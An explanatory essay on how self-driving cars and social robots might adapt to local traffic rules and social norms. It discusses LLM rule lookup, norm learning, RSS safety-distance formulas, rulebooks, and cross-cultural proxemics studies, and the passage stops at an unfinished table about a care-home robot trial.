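Some local rules are written down, and a language model can read them. *Driving Everywhere with Large Language Model Policy Adaptation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes LLaDA, a system that uses the local driver's handbook to revise a driving plan. It receives the plan, the handbook, and descriptions of the scene and anything unexpected. The language model, GPT-4, picks one or two keywords, and the system finds the handbook paragraphs that contain them. GPT-4 then reads those paragraphs and writes a new plan.

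In the paper's main example, a car that normally drives in California is about to turn right on red in New York City when somebody honks. The system looks up turning on red, finds that the city prohibits it and cancels the turn. In another example, drivers behind keep honking at a car in the leftmost lane of a German motorway, and the system recommends moving right. In both cases, the system uses honking as a hint that it has missed a rule. Honking is a less useful hint in a city where people honk all the time.

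Li and colleagues tested whether the handbook improves driving. They trained a planner on recordings from Singapore, where people drive on the left, and tested it on recordings from Boston, where they drive on the right. With LLaDA's advice, the planned path was on average 0.62 metres from the human driver's, compared with 0.63 metres without it, and the collision rate was 0.56% instead of 0.58%. Gains this small are weak evidence that reading the rules helped.

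A survey of 24 people had more favorable results. Respondents judged eight pieces of advice, rating the advice very or extremely useful in 82.8% of answers and agreeing in 70.3% that it strictly followed the local law. But they may not have known the local law well, since three-quarters of them were American and many of the cases were set elsewhere.

One of the paper's examples contains a mistake that such a survey could easily miss. When an emergency vehicle approaches on a German motorway, LLaDA's instruction is to move right, as an American driver would. But German drivers in slow traffic have to open a corridor between the leftmost lane and the one beside it. A driver in the leftmost lane who moved right would block the corridor.

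Later work deals with some of these problems. *DriveMCP* (2026), a design for driver assistance, keeps a separate pack of rules for each jurisdiction. Engineers can add a region without retraining the whole system, and the software records which version of the rules it used so that people can check its advice later. This matters because traffic rules can differ between cities in the same country and change on specific dates. *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (2026), which makes this point, proposes software that turns traffic law into driving requirements for each situation.

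Researchers have also built tests of how well AI models know local rules. *DriveCombo* (2026) names the jurisdiction in every question. In *GeoDrive-Bench*, Ma, Xiao and Jiang (2026) instead make the model work out the country from signs, number plates and road markings. Their 5,053 multiple-choice questions cover China, Japan, Singapore, Britain, India and the United States. They kept only questions whose answer depends on the country's rules, which they checked by applying other countries' rules to the same scene.

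Ma and colleagues tested nine models that can interpret images. On the same kind of task, the open models' accuracy varied by tens of percentage points between countries. Most mistakes occurred because the model lacked the local rule, and fewer because it misread the picture. Giving a model the right rule removed much of the gap, but giving it a rule that didn't fit the scene made its answers much worse. The models tended to apply whatever rule they were given without checking it against the picture.

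This weakness could matter at a border, where a car might still have the previous country's rules loaded. But a robotaxi should rarely need to work out the country from number plates, because its operator knows which city it is in.

Ma and colleagues also trained models to apply the rules without looking them up. One copy of a model answers with the handbook supplied, and a second copy learns to give the same answers without it. The second copy did at least as well as the original model did when given the right rule. But a rule stored this way is harder to inspect, and engineers would have to retrain the model when the law changed, whereas a rule pack needs only a new file.

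All these systems mostly learn law, though their builders talk about driving culture. A typical question in *GeoDrive-Bench* is whether a car may turn right on a red light. A handbook rarely covers how small a gap a driver may take, and it won't include the fact that people at a particular Belgian junction give way to the busier road.

People from different places may also agree more about traffic than their driving suggests. In *Robusto-2*, Cespedes, Chincha and colleagues (2026) showed short dashcam clips from Lima and New York City to ten drivers from each city and to ten AI models. The drivers rated how hazardous each scene was, said who had the right of way, and explained what might have caused a crash. Drivers from both cities gave similar answers, while the models' answers differed from theirs.

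The study is too small to show that Lima and New York share norms. All the drivers were students aged 18 to 30 who answered in English, and rating a hazard is different from deciding whether to push into a gap. Cespedes and colleagues also chose the clips on which AI models disagreed most with each other, which may have exaggerated the difference between models and people.

### Working out the rules

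Weights and habits are hard for a person to check. A regulator can't tell from twelve numbers whether a car will push in front of a bus. Some researchers therefore want machines to learn explicit rules that people can read and dispute.

In *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts*, Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle write each norm as a statement that an action is obligatory, forbidden or permitted in a given context. They give each statement a range between 0 and 1. The middle of the range shows how well the evidence supports the norm, and a wider range means there is less evidence. A range from 0 to 1 means the machine has no evidence either way.

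In one experiment, researchers showed people pictures of places such as a library and a boardroom, and asked whether particular actions were permitted there. They then fed the answers to a simulated agent as it moved from the library into the boardroom. For talking in the library, which 42% of people thought was permitted, the agent ended with a range of 0.27 to 0.64. For walking, it ended with 0.57 to 0.94 in the library and 0.21 to 0.57 in the boardroom, so it had learned that whether an action is acceptable can depend on the room.

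A second agent was unsure where the library ended and counted some answers about the boardroom as evidence about the library. Its final range for talking in the library was 0.57 to 0.78. This range is narrower than the first agent's, which means the second agent was more confident, but the true figure falls outside it. An automated vehicle could make the same mistake at the edge of a school zone.

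The agent learned from people's answers to a question about permission, although the paper describes this as learning from observation. Asking people is an advantage when the aim is to find out what they approve of. *What am I allowed to do here?* (2020) used the same kind of rule on a real robot, Pepper, which sought out the norms for each new setting it met.

*Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Tan, 2024) describes software that infers rules from behaviour alone. For each rule on a list of possible rules, the software calculates how likely each observed action would be with and without that rule. The strongest evidence comes from somebody passing up an obvious benefit, since a rule would explain why.

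Suppose drivers are queuing for an exit beside an empty lane, and the software starts by giving a 5% chance that they follow a rule against cutting in. Without the rule, half of them would use the empty lane to cut in, but with it only 2% would (these numbers are invented). Each driver who joins the back of the queue roughly doubles the odds that there is a rule. After nine such drivers, the estimate reaches 96%. If the next driver cuts in, it falls to 47%.

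In the experiment, simulated agents gathered apples beside a river that they had to keep clean. Three experienced agents followed five rules, such as not taking apples from somebody else's land. A newcomer watched them for 300 steps and judged which of 68 possible rules were in force. It found 83% of the real rules, but only 32% of the rules it adopted were real.

The newcomer learned some of the false rules because certain situations never arose. The experienced agents kept the river fairly clean, so the newcomer never saw anyone move while it was more than 55% dirty, and concluded that moving was forbidden at that level. Oldenburg and Tan call these "accidentally fulfilled prohibitions". An automated vehicle might similarly conclude that people mustn't overtake on a street where they never need to. The newcomer also failed to learn a real duty to pay the agent who cleaned the river, because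 the agents often found that duty hard to carry out.

The researchers then started three agents with no established rules. The agents came to agree on a set of norms by watching each other and trying out possible rules, and many of these norms served no purpose. If a company's robotaxis learned from each other, they could likewise adopt a "local norm" that no resident had ever followed.

### Why frequency is not approval

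Two towns could each have 70% of drivers exceeding the speed limit on the main road. In the first, people think the limit is too low and nobody minds speeding. In the second, most people disapprove of speeding, including many who speed because they think everyone else is happy with it. If the cars move in the same way, recordings from the two towns will be identical, so software that learns only from them must produce the same result for both, no matter how much data it has or how advanced it is.

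Besides following distance, Huang and colleagues studied the speeds of 2,468 drivers around Ann Arbor, Michigan, when traffic was flowing freely. People drove well above the limit on highways, especially where the limit was low, but close to it on local roads. A car that learned from the most common behavior would speed on highways and roughly keep to the limit in town. The recordings don't show whether Michigan drivers approve of speeding, and surveys elsewhere suggest that many might not.

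*Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (2019) gives the example of a beach on a hot day, where many people eat ice cream and many stand in line to buy it. Both behaviors are common, but only standing in line follows a norm, so a machine can't identify the norm by counting how often each occurs. Bicchieri's definition requires both that enough others follow a norm and that enough others expect it, and recordings of movement are evidence mainly for the first condition.

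Prohibitions are even harder to learn from how often people do something, because people who obey them usually do nothing visible. A recording of a street where nobody double-parks looks the same whether double-parking is taboo or everyone has a garage.

When people pass up something they want, a machine can treat that as evidence of a norm. People at the ice cream stand would rather be served at once, so their waiting suggests a norm. So does a driver giving up an open gap for someone else. But this helps only with norms that people follow. If 40% of drivers cut into the exit queue and everyone else resents it, the rule-learning software in the example would soon infer that no norm forbids cutting in.

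Signs of disapproval are better evidence of what people demand. If drivers honk, shout or close the gap when somebody cuts in, they probably think cutting in is wrong, even if it happens all day. Oldenburg and Tan note that a sanction gives people a reason to comply and is also evidence that a norm exists. But where almost everyone complies, a learner will see few sanctions, as *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* points out. Sanctions also depend on who can impose them. A driver can honk, but a pedestrian who steps back from the kerb in fright may make no sound. And drivers may honk at someone for keeping to the speed limit, so honking can enforce a habit that most residents dislike.

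Apologies are less likely to mislead in this way, because they come from the person who benefited. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that drivers who push in raise a hand to the car behind 30% of the time in a city where people consider pushing in rude, and 5% of the time in a city where they consider it normal. Seeing three out of ten such drivers raise a hand would be about 25 times as likely in the first city. The gesture could mean thanks instead of apology, but thanks would also suggest that the driver regarded the gap as a favour. Cameras would have to pick up small gestures through a windscreen, and the software would need to know what they mean locally.

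Complaints can reveal harm that doesn't show up in traffic, such as the honking in the San Francisco car park that woke the neighbours. But they are a poor measure of how many people object, because some residents complain readily and others don't know whom to contact. A company could treat them as a reason to investigate a habit and then ask a wider group of people.

Direct questions are the most reliable way to distinguish a habit that people endorse from one that persists because each person misjudges what the others think. Researchers can ask people how they merge, how they think others merge, whether they think pushing in is acceptable, and whether they think others accept it. Respondents may still give the answer that sounds responsible, so a company would need recordings as well. It would also have to ask people who don't drive.

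Even a norm that everyone endorses may not apply to machines. *When in Rome, do as Bayesians do* studies how people work out whether a norm applies to everyone or only to a certain group. Local drivers might forgive a neighbour for edging out of a side road but object when a robotaxi does it. Observations of human drivers alone provide no evidence of whether people would accept the same behaviour from a machine. Researchers would have to ask people about machines specifically or watch how they respond to them.

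### How companies learn a city

In 2015 Nissan hired the anthropologist Melissa Cefkin for its research centre in Silicon Valley, where a team studied how drivers, cyclists and pedestrians work out who goes first. An observer on the pavement can ask a pedestrian why they stepped back, but the work is slow and somebody has to repeat it in each city.

The London company Wayve relies on learned driving instead. It trains a general model on driving from many places and says the model needs relatively little local data to adapt to a new country. In 2025, Nissan demonstrated a car with Wayve's software in central Tokyo. The approach resembles the archetype and its local weights and raises the same question, because a car can adapt to Tokyo's roads and signs without learning what people there think is polite.

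Momenta, a Chinese company, announced in 2025 that it would test automated vehicles in Munich with Uber. Lu and colleagues used the opposite move, from Germany to China, as a main example. If Momenta's software has learned the short following distances found in Chinese recordings, engineers will need to know whether drivers kept those distances out of local preference or because the roads were full. A car that had learned to follow closely only in dense traffic might need little correction in Munich, but one that followed closely everywhere could alarm the driver in front.

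Waymo says it compares its software's performance in each new city with an established baseline and refines it for local conditions. In Tokyo, local taxi drivers began driving its cars in 2025 to map the streets and collect data. For London, it announced a period of testing with trained specialists on board. Taxi drivers know a city's habits better than almost anyone, but they also spend their working day trying to save time. If a company used their driving as its model of Tokyo, its cars would learn to merge like taxi drivers, which may not be how other residents merge or how they want taxis to merge.

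## How can local manners be kept within fixed safety limits?

A company can fix some safety rules for its cars in advance and let local data, such as data on how Tokyo's taxi drivers merge, change only what those rules leave open. Engineers do this mainly with formulas for how much room a car must leave and with ranked lists of rules that put safety at the top.

### A formula for following distance

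The best-known formulas belong to Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) of the driving-technology company Mobileye proposed in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They started from the legal duty of care, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. No car can promise never to be in a crash, because a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway can't escape a neighbour who swerves into it. RSS therefore has a narrower aim, which is a car that never causes a crash and can make up for other people's reasonable mistakes. It has five rules:

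- Don't run into someone from behind.
- Don't cut in recklessly.
- Treat right of way as something others give you, not something you take.
- Take care where you can't see well.
- If you can avoid a crash without causing another, do so.

Under the third rule, for example, a driver with a green light must still brake for a car stuck in the junction if there is room to stop.

Each rule has a mathematical version. For the first, the smallest safe distance between two cars travelling in the same direction is

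d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B)

or zero if the result is negative. The symbols are:

- d, the distance from the front of the rear car to the back of the car ahead
- v and u, the speeds of the rear car and the car ahead
- ρ (rho), the rear car's response time
- a, the most the rear car might accelerate during that time
- b, the least it will brake afterwards
- B, the hardest the car ahead might brake

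The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, if it speeds up the whole time. The third is its braking distance. The last is the braking distance of the car ahead, which gives the rear car some extra room.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). The rear car might accelerate at 2 m/s² while it responds, and the car ahead might brake at 8 m/s².

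| | Cautious settings | Brisk settings |
|---|---|---|
| Response time | 1 s | 0.5 s |
| Rear car's braking | 4 m/s² | 6 m/s² |
| Distance covered while responding | 21 m | 10.25 m |
| Rear car's braking distance | 60.5 m | 36.75 m |
| Braking distance of the car ahead | 25 m | 25 m |
| Safe following distance | 56.5 m | 22 m |

Drivers on Michigan highways kept an average time gap that works out to about 28 metres at this speed. The same formula can therefore make a car stay twice as far back as those drivers or follow more closely than they do.

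If the gap falls below d, the rear car must brake at b or harder once its response time is over, until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that always does this will never hit the car ahead, as long as the car ahead doesn't reverse or brake harder than B. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, explains that RSS is more a way of breaking safety down into conditions engineers can check than a way of driving.

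### Manners as assumptions

The proof does not set the values of ρ, a, b and B, so someone has to choose them. In an Intel paper, *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, Weast (2020) argues that the meaning of a "safe distance" may differ between Germany and Italy, and that engineers can tune the values to local expectations. Mobileye's *Autonomous vehicle technology everywhere in every way for everyone* likewise describes five universal rules with settings that fit local driving cultures. RSS is meant to permit assertive driving and forbid aggressive driving, and *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) points out that the difference depends on what a society accepts.

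At a merge, the rear car in the formula is the one behind the merging car. Suppose the merging car and the queue are both moving at 3 m/s. The driver behind takes a second to respond and then brakes at 4 m/s², while the merging car might brake at 8 m/s². If the developer assumes that the driver behind might accelerate at 2 m/s² to close the gap, the merging car needs 6.6 metres behind it. Assuming instead that drivers in this city never speed up to close a gap nearly halves that distance, to 3.6 metres.

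*Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) fits the formula to a German rule of thumb called "halber Tacho", or half the speedometer, which says a driver at 100 km/h should leave 50 metres. The paper sets b to 6 m/s² so that the RSS distance roughly agrees with this rule. With the paper's other values, the formula gives 48 metres at that speed.

This was a reasonable choice for analysing recordings of German traffic, but it would be a risky way to set up a car. The value of b should be the braking the car can reliably achieve, not the figure that produces the customary distance. If rain cut both cars' braking by a third, the formula would give 64 metres, but the German rule of thumb would still give 50. A developer who wanted to respect a local custom could instead calculate the physical minimum first and then add a courtesy margin that varies by country, so that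 the local setting could only lengthen the gap.

### What should a car be ready for?

If developers each choose their own assumptions, they can produce very different cars that all follow RSS. IEEE 2846, a standard published by the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) in April 2022, lists the assumptions about other road users that every developer must at least consider. An overview by IEEE (2022) defines behaviour as "reasonably foreseeable" if it is technically possible and happens at a credible or measurable rate.

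The standard sets out what a developer must consider about other road users in common situations. When a car follows another vehicle, the developer has to assume a maximum for how hard that vehicle might brake. When it drives beside someone, the developer needs limits for the other person's sideways speed and acceleration and for their response time. At junctions, the developer has to consider that others may ignore their duty to yield, or give up their right of way.

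IEEE 2846 lists these limits but gives no numbers for them. IEEE knew of only two comparable assumptions in regulation at the time. Germany let developers assume that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 m/s², and a United Nations regulation treated any braking above 5 m/s² by an automated lane-keeping system as an emergency manoeuvre. With the German figure, the car with brisk settings would have to follow at 27 metres instead of 22.

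The values can vary by region. A non-binding part of the standard lists regional differences in behaviour and human rule-breaking among the things a safety model can allow for, but it does not specify which values should differ or by how much.

The definition of "reasonably foreseeable" also allows less regional variation than average behaviour would suggest. Pedestrians cross on red far less often in Nagoya than in Strasbourg, but Nagoya's rate of 2% of recorded crossings is still measurable, so a car must be able to stop for them in both cities.

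Typical habits are a poor basis for a safety limit because people vary widely. In *Predicting Pedestrian Crossing Behavior in Germany and Japan* (2024), participants in Japan waited a median of 12.7 seconds to cross, against 9.5 seconds in Germany, and chose larger gaps between cars. But the middle half of the Japanese waiting times spanned about 10 seconds, three times the difference between the two medians. A car programmed to expect pedestrians in Japan to wait would be most dangerous to those who cross sooner.

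IEEE has since added guidance to the standard on finding and checking suitable values (IEEE, 2024), and it lists a 2025 amendment that covers lane changes and more types of road user. These documents still don't guarantee that a vehicle is safe overall, as IEEE states.

*Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that IEEE 2846 covers what other people might do, and proposes adding a framework for what those people might reasonably expect the automated vehicle to do. A car could be ready for every foreseeable move by a pedestrian and still stop or start in ways that confuse them.

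### Taking the numbers from local traffic

Researchers have started to estimate the missing numbers from recordings. Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023) used the IEEE 2846 method to turn recorded behaviour into numerical limits. *RSS Model Calibration and Evaluation for AV Driving Safety* (2021) fitted RSS to traffic in Los Angeles. Elli (2021), presenting this kind of calibration, describes three hours of recordings of more than 30,000 vehicles at two freeway sites. The procedure selects values that bring the RSS distance as close as possible to the distances drivers kept in safe situations.

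The problem is how the procedure defines safe driving. Elli classed a situation as safety-critical if a vehicle braked at 4 m/s² or harder, and only 0.15% of cases qualified. An hour of tailgating without hard braking therefore counts as safe driving. The procedure does check its results against the safety-critical cases, but there are few of them. In a city where many people tailgate without having to brake hard, a limit fitted this way could permit tailgating.

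*Pedestrian Safety in an Automated Driving Environment* (2025) calibrated RSS for encounters with pedestrians, using data from Shanghai. We can't use its results to judge whether Shanghai needs different limits from Los Angeles, because the Los Angeles study covered cars on freeways. Taourarti and colleagues found considerable overlap between countries' car-following data, which suggests that the differences in limits might be modest.

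Weather and road surface may matter more than nationality. *VLM-CASE* (2026) reviews earlier calibration work and concludes that no single set of RSS values suits all conditions. Values that match average human driving may be too risky on a slippery road and too cautious on a dry one. The paper proposes using a model that interprets images to adjust the safety distances as the car drives. That could work better than one setting per country, but the model could misread an image and loosen the limit, so the car would still need a minimum that the model can't change.

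### A stopped van and a solid line

A car must also make decisions that distance formulas don't settle, such as whether to cross a line or how long to wait. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes the method that the self-driving company nuTonomy used for such decisions. A rulebook is a set of rules with priorities. Each rule scores every possible course of action by how badly it breaks that rule, with 0 for full compliance. When the rules are in strict order, the car compares its options on the highest rule first and considers a lower rule only if the options tie on every rule above it.

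Suppose a van has stopped in front of a self-driving car. Their lane has a solid line along its edge, and no oncoming traffic is near. The car can wait, squeeze past inside the lane, or cross the line and leave plenty of room. The scores below are invented.

| Rule | Wait | Squeeze past | Cross the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't hit anyone or force an oncoming driver to brake | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stay a metre from the van (metres short) | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
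| Stay inside the line (seconds outside) | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Don't hold up traffic (seconds of delay) | 180 | 5 | 5 |

The collision rule and the clearance rule come first in every city, so the car never squeezes past. The developer then ranks the line against delay according to what people in each city expect of drivers. The car waits for three minutes where they expect drivers to respect the line, and crosses where they expect drivers to go round. If an oncoming driver would have to brake, crossing breaks the top rule and the car waits in both cities.

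Censi and colleagues tested a similar choice in their planning software. The top rule in both versions was not to get stuck behind a stationary vehicle. When clearance ranked above lane keeping, the planned path crossed the lane boundary to leave enough room. When lane keeping ranked above clearance, the path stayed in the lane and passed too close to the vehicle. Both of the invented cities avoid passing too close only because their shared rules include clearance, so a developer has to decide carefully which rules can vary locally.

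The method has a useful guarantee. A company can write a base rulebook for the whole world and then make regional versions by settling priorities that the base leaves open, merging rules of equal rank, or adding new rules at the bottom. Censi and colleagues prove that these changes never reverse a strict preference that the base rulebook already contains. If the base puts avoiding a collision above saving time, no regional version made this way can swap them. (*Cross-Border Legal Adaptation of Autonomous Vehicle Design* does something related for written law: the 2025 paper sorts British and American traffic rules into four levels according to how binding they are.)

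But strict ranking can be crude. In the second city, the car would stay over the line for any length of time to save one second, as long as nobody was coming. Combining the two rules in a weighted sum avoids this. If a second over the line counts as much as 20 seconds of delay, crossing scores 105 and waiting scores 180, so the car crosses. If it counts as much as 40 seconds, crossing scores 205 and the car waits. Local data could set that weight, much as Lu and colleagues adjusted theirs. The right priorities may also depend more on the situation than on the city. *ScenicRules* (2026), a set of driving tests built on rulebooks, lets priorities vary by scenario and notes that hesitation can cause confusion in dense traffic.

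Censi and colleagues also suggest learning values such as the minimum clearance from local data. They argue that this can never compromise safety, even if somebody tampers with the data, because the safety rules take priority. This claim is too strong, since those rules protect people only from dangers that the software predicts. If a car learned from local drivers to pass parked vans at 30 centimetres, the collision rule would prevent it from doing so only when the software predicted that a door was about to open.

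People can also disagree about the top rules. In another experiment, two vehicles suddenly appear about 12 metres ahead, one of them driving the wrong way in the car's own lane, and the car can't stop in time. If all collisions count equally, the car swerves and hits the vehicle in the opposite lane, because the longer path gives it more distance to slow down. If avoiding collisions that would be its own fault matters more, the car stays in its lane and hits the wrong-way vehicle at a higher speed. A company that used the second rulebook everywhere would apply one rule about fault, but courts in different countries might disagree about who was at fault in a given crash.

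### Expecting too much of others

Developers who assume good behaviour will set limits that fail where it is rare. Suppose the car with brisk settings follows at 22 metres and the car ahead brakes at 10 m/s² instead of the assumed 8. If the rear car accelerates while it responds and then brakes at only 6 m/s², as the formula allows, it will hit the car ahead at about 28 km/h. The proof is still correct, but it applies only when the car ahead brakes at no more than 8 m/s².

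The car ahead may also be automated. *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems* (2026) points out that IEEE 2846 doesn't prescribe how a car should behave or be tested, and doesn't guarantee that two vehicles that follow it will be safe with each other. If one company's cars brake at up to 10 m/s² and another's assume that other cars brake at no more than 8 m/s², the crash in the example could happen even if both cars meet their makers' limits. Companies in the same city therefore need to agree on some values, whether or not those values match how local people drive.

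RSS's fifth rule is a partial remedy. If another driver doesn't respond as they should, the car has to brake or swerve to avoid the crash, provided it doesn't cause another. But the car may have no safe place to swerve, for example if there is a wall on one side and a cyclist on the other.

The assumptions also determine who is responsible. If the developer assumes that the driver behind responds within one second, a driver who takes a second and a half has not responded properly under RSS, and the car that pulled in front is not responsible. Assuming shorter response times in a city where drivers tend to react quickly would shift responsibility onto slower drivers there, including older people and visitors.

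### Expecting too little

A developer who assumes the worst has the opposite problem. If the developer assumes the car ahead might stop instantly, the safe distance at 20 m/s rises to 47 metres with brisk settings and 81.5 metres with cautious ones. Weast argues that a car prepared for others to brake like race cars would leave gaps so long that it worsened traffic and annoyed other drivers. At a merge, no gap in the queue is big enough if the driver behind might never brake. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject the idea that a car should change lanes only when nobody else has to adjust, because in most societies such a car would block traffic, as the freezing robot does.

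On the open road, keeping a long gap delays passengers less than one might expect. When another vehicle cuts into a gap of 56.5 metres, the car has to drop back by at most about 60 metres, including the length of that vehicle. At 20 m/s, this delays the car by three seconds, so 20 such drivers would delay it by a minute. The repeated slowing may bother the drivers behind more than the delay bothers the passengers.

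Merging is harder, but a car can often do it without optimistic assumptions about how the city's drivers behave. Suppose the queue is again moving at 3 m/s, with 4 metres between the merging car and the driver behind. The car needs 6.6 metres, so it can't merge yet. It edges towards the line without leaving its lane. If the driver behind slows to 2 m/s, the required distance falls to 4.4 metres while the gap grows by a metre every second, and the car can merge about half a second later. If the driver doesn't slow down, the car stays in its lane.

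The limit in this example is the same in every city, and it still leaves room for a driver who changes their mind and accelerates. Only the way the car tries to merge varies with local habits. It could edge over early and keep trying where people push in, or signal and hang back where they wait. With the limit in place, a failed attempt would usually end in a short delay instead of a collision, which lowers C in the earlier merge calculation. Merging is therefore worth trying even when other drivers are less likely to yield.

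The car would still be unable to join some queues. At 1 m/s, it needs about 3.1 metres behind it, or 1.4 metres if the driver behind has stopped. In a city where drivers leave less than that and never stop for anyone, local drivers may get in by forcing the driver behind to brake or hit them. An automated car that kept within its limits would have to wait, take another route or ask for remote help. A regulator might accept a smaller margin at walking pace, where a mistake would only damage bodywork, but that reasoning doesn't apply if a cyclist is in the gap.

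A company could let local data tighten the safety limit but never loosen it beyond a common minimum. Its cars would then follow at longer distances in cities where people often brake hard, and at the minimum distance elsewhere. This gives up some convenience in orderly cities. The cars would also stand out most in the cities with the roughest driving, where staying back differs most from what local drivers do.

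Testers can also assess safety and manners separately. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) does this for Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system. When another vehicle cut in ahead of it, the system avoided a collision in all 108 runs and passed. But on a scale of cautiousness based on human driving, 98 runs were "Ultra-Conservative". Its average braking stayed between 1.65 and 2.07 m/s², although the braking required ranged from 0.11 to 4.88 m/s². A regulator could use the same pass mark for collisions everywhere and base the cautiousness scale on drivers from the city where the car will operate.

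## Do robots on pavements and in buildings face the same choice?

Fixed safety limits answer fewer questions for robots that move among people on foot than for cars. A delivery robot that moves at 1 metre per second, reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes gently can stop within about 70 centimetres, so its mistakes seldom injure anyone. It can still crowd somebody in a lift, cut between two people who are talking, or block a doorway. Written law covers little of this, because people on foot mostly rely on informal norms to pass and approach each other. The developer therefore has to decide how close the robot may come and who makes way, with less legal guidance than a car developer has.

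### How close is too close?

In the 1960s the anthropologist Edward Hall divided the world into "contact" cultures, where people stand close and touch often, and "noncontact" cultures, where they don't. He classed southern Europe, Latin America and the Arab countries as contact cultures, and North America, northern Europe and Asia as noncontact. Much of the early evidence for this division was anecdotal.

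In *Preferred Interpersonal Distances* (2017), Sorokowska, Sorokowski and colleagues asked 8,943 people in 42 countries to imagine being one of two figures in a drawing and mark how close the other could come before a conversation became uncomfortable. On average, participants wanted 135 cm between themselves and a stranger, 92 cm for an acquaintance and 32 cm for someone close to them.

Countries differed significantly, but a single label such as "distant" would not describe a country well. Romanians kept the most distance from strangers but some of the least from people they knew well, according to MinnPost's *How we define 'personal space' varies from person to person* (2017). The Romanian sample had only 56 people, 48 of them women. A distance setting that suited a delivery robot in Bucharest might therefore be wrong for a household robot that had been with a family for a year.

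Climate predicted some of the variation in preferred distance. For each extra degree of average temperature, people let strangers come about 0.8 cm closer but kept friends and others they knew well about 1.3 cm further away. Women wanted nearly 4 cm more than men between themselves and a stranger. National wealth and loyalty to one's own group did not predict preferred distance.

Respondents marked these distances on paper while imagining another person, and people may behave differently when a robot approaches them. The distances are also for conversation, and nobody can keep 135 cm from every stranger on a pavement 1.8 metres wide. Preferences can also change quickly. Two large international surveys, one from before the Covid-19 pandemic and one from mid-2021, suggest that preferred distances grew by 54%. A developer who had stored a table of national distances in 2019 would have had to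 replace it two years later.

### Experiments with robots

*Investigating the influence of culture on proxemic behaviors for humanoid robots* (Eresha, Häring and colleagues, 2013) tested whether people apply their culture's habits of personal distance to robots. Twelve Arab and twelve German participants each placed one humanoid robot at a comfortable distance from another, as if the two were chatting. In a separate task, they placed the robot again and then joined the imagined conversation themselves. The robots were 56 cm tall and neither moved nor spoke.

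| Average distance | Arab participants | German participants |
|---|---|---|
| Between two robots talking to each other | 40 cm | 42 cm |
| Between the robots when the participant joins in | 60 cm | 59 cm |
| From the participant to the robots | 66 cm | 86 cm |

The groups differed only in where they stood themselves, and that 20 cm gap is no larger than the typical variation within each group (the standard deviation was 20 cm for Arabs and 26 cm for Germans). If the distances follow a bell curve, the Arab participant would stand further away than the German one in about 27% of random pairs. Eresha and colleagues put the probability of such a gap arising by chance below 1%, but a simple test on their published averages, with 12 people in each group, gives about 5%, so the gap is less certain than they report.

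In a second experiment, with mostly the same people, the robots walked up to the participant and stopped at either 65 or 85 cm. They spoke gibberish so that their words wouldn't influence anyone, though two Germans thought the robots were planning an attack. Half of each group preferred the shorter distance and half the longer one, and about half the participants hadn't noticed any difference. Among those who had noticed and weren't distracted by something else, five of six Arabs preferred the "Arab" distance and four of seven Germans the "German" one.

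Anxiety about robots mattered more than nationality. People who preferred the closer setting scored 2.75 on a scale of negative attitudes to robots, compared with 3.68 for those who preferred the further one. The Arab and German averages on the same scale were almost identical.

Larger surveys give designers little reason to trust Hall's classification. *Cultural Differences in how an Engagement-Seeking Robot should Approach a Group* (2014) reports an online survey of 181 people in China, Argentina and the United States on how a robot should approach a group. Respondents generally wanted the robot to stay out of people's intimate space. Chinese respondents accepted closer approaches than Americans did, and Argentinians answered much like Americans. Under Hall's classification, the Chinese should have wanted more room than Americans, and the Argentinians less, so a robot with defaults based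 on it would have been wrong in both countries. However, because the survey was online, respondents judged the robot's approach without having a robot physically near them.

Broad regional categories also hide differences between neighbouring countries. *Understanding Cultural Preferences for Social Robots* (2021) surveyed 794 people in Germany, Egypt, Jordan and Saudi Arabia about the roles, looks and abilities they wanted in a robot, and found that preferences varied even among countries with similar cultural backgrounds. The "Arab" category used in the distance experiment may therefore be too broad to be a useful setting for a robot.

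### Starting from a default and correcting it

If individuals differ this much, a robot could start with a guess based on culture and then adjust to the person. CARESSES, a project of European and Japanese universities and companies, built robots for older people on this principle. Its position paper, *Paving the Way for Culturally Competent Robots* (2018), treats a person's national culture only as a hint about their cultural identity and allows for individual differences.

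In *Knowledge Representation for Culturally Competent Personal Robots*, Bruno, Recchiuto and colleagues describe how the software stores knowledge in three layers. The first holds general concepts, such as greetings or meals, the second information and statistics about particular cultures, and the third what the robot has learned about one person. A network of probabilities connects related concepts, so an answer about one habit changes the robot's estimates of others. The researchers tested the system on 122 habits, attitudes and social norms with 159 Italian and German volunteers.

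A simplified example with distance shows how quickly a robot's default stops mattering. Suppose one robot starts at 66 cm and another at 86 cm, the two averages from the experiment, and both meet someone who likes to stand at 110 cm. Suppose also that one observation of this person is about as reliable as the group average, so the robots weight them equally. After one observation, their estimates are 88 and 98 cm. After four they are 101 and 105 cm, and after nine they differ by only 2 cm. A care robot would collect that many observations within days, while a robotaxi may never meet the same driver twice.

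### The trial in care homes

*The CARESSES Randomised Controlled Trial* (Papadopoulos, Castro and colleagues, 2021) reports a test of the CARESSES project's software in eight care homes in England and one in Japan. Some residents had a humanoid robot, Pepper, for up to 18 hours over two weeks. One version started with a store of knowledge about the resident's own culture (English, Indian or Japanese). It might wave to an English resident and bring up football or the Second World War. The generic version had a smaller store that wasn't tied to any culture, so it might bow to the same resident and ask about sumo wrestling. In the second week, both versions adapted to the resident's answers. A third group had no robot.

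The table shows average scores for emotional wellbeing, on a scale where 100 is best.

| | Residents | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
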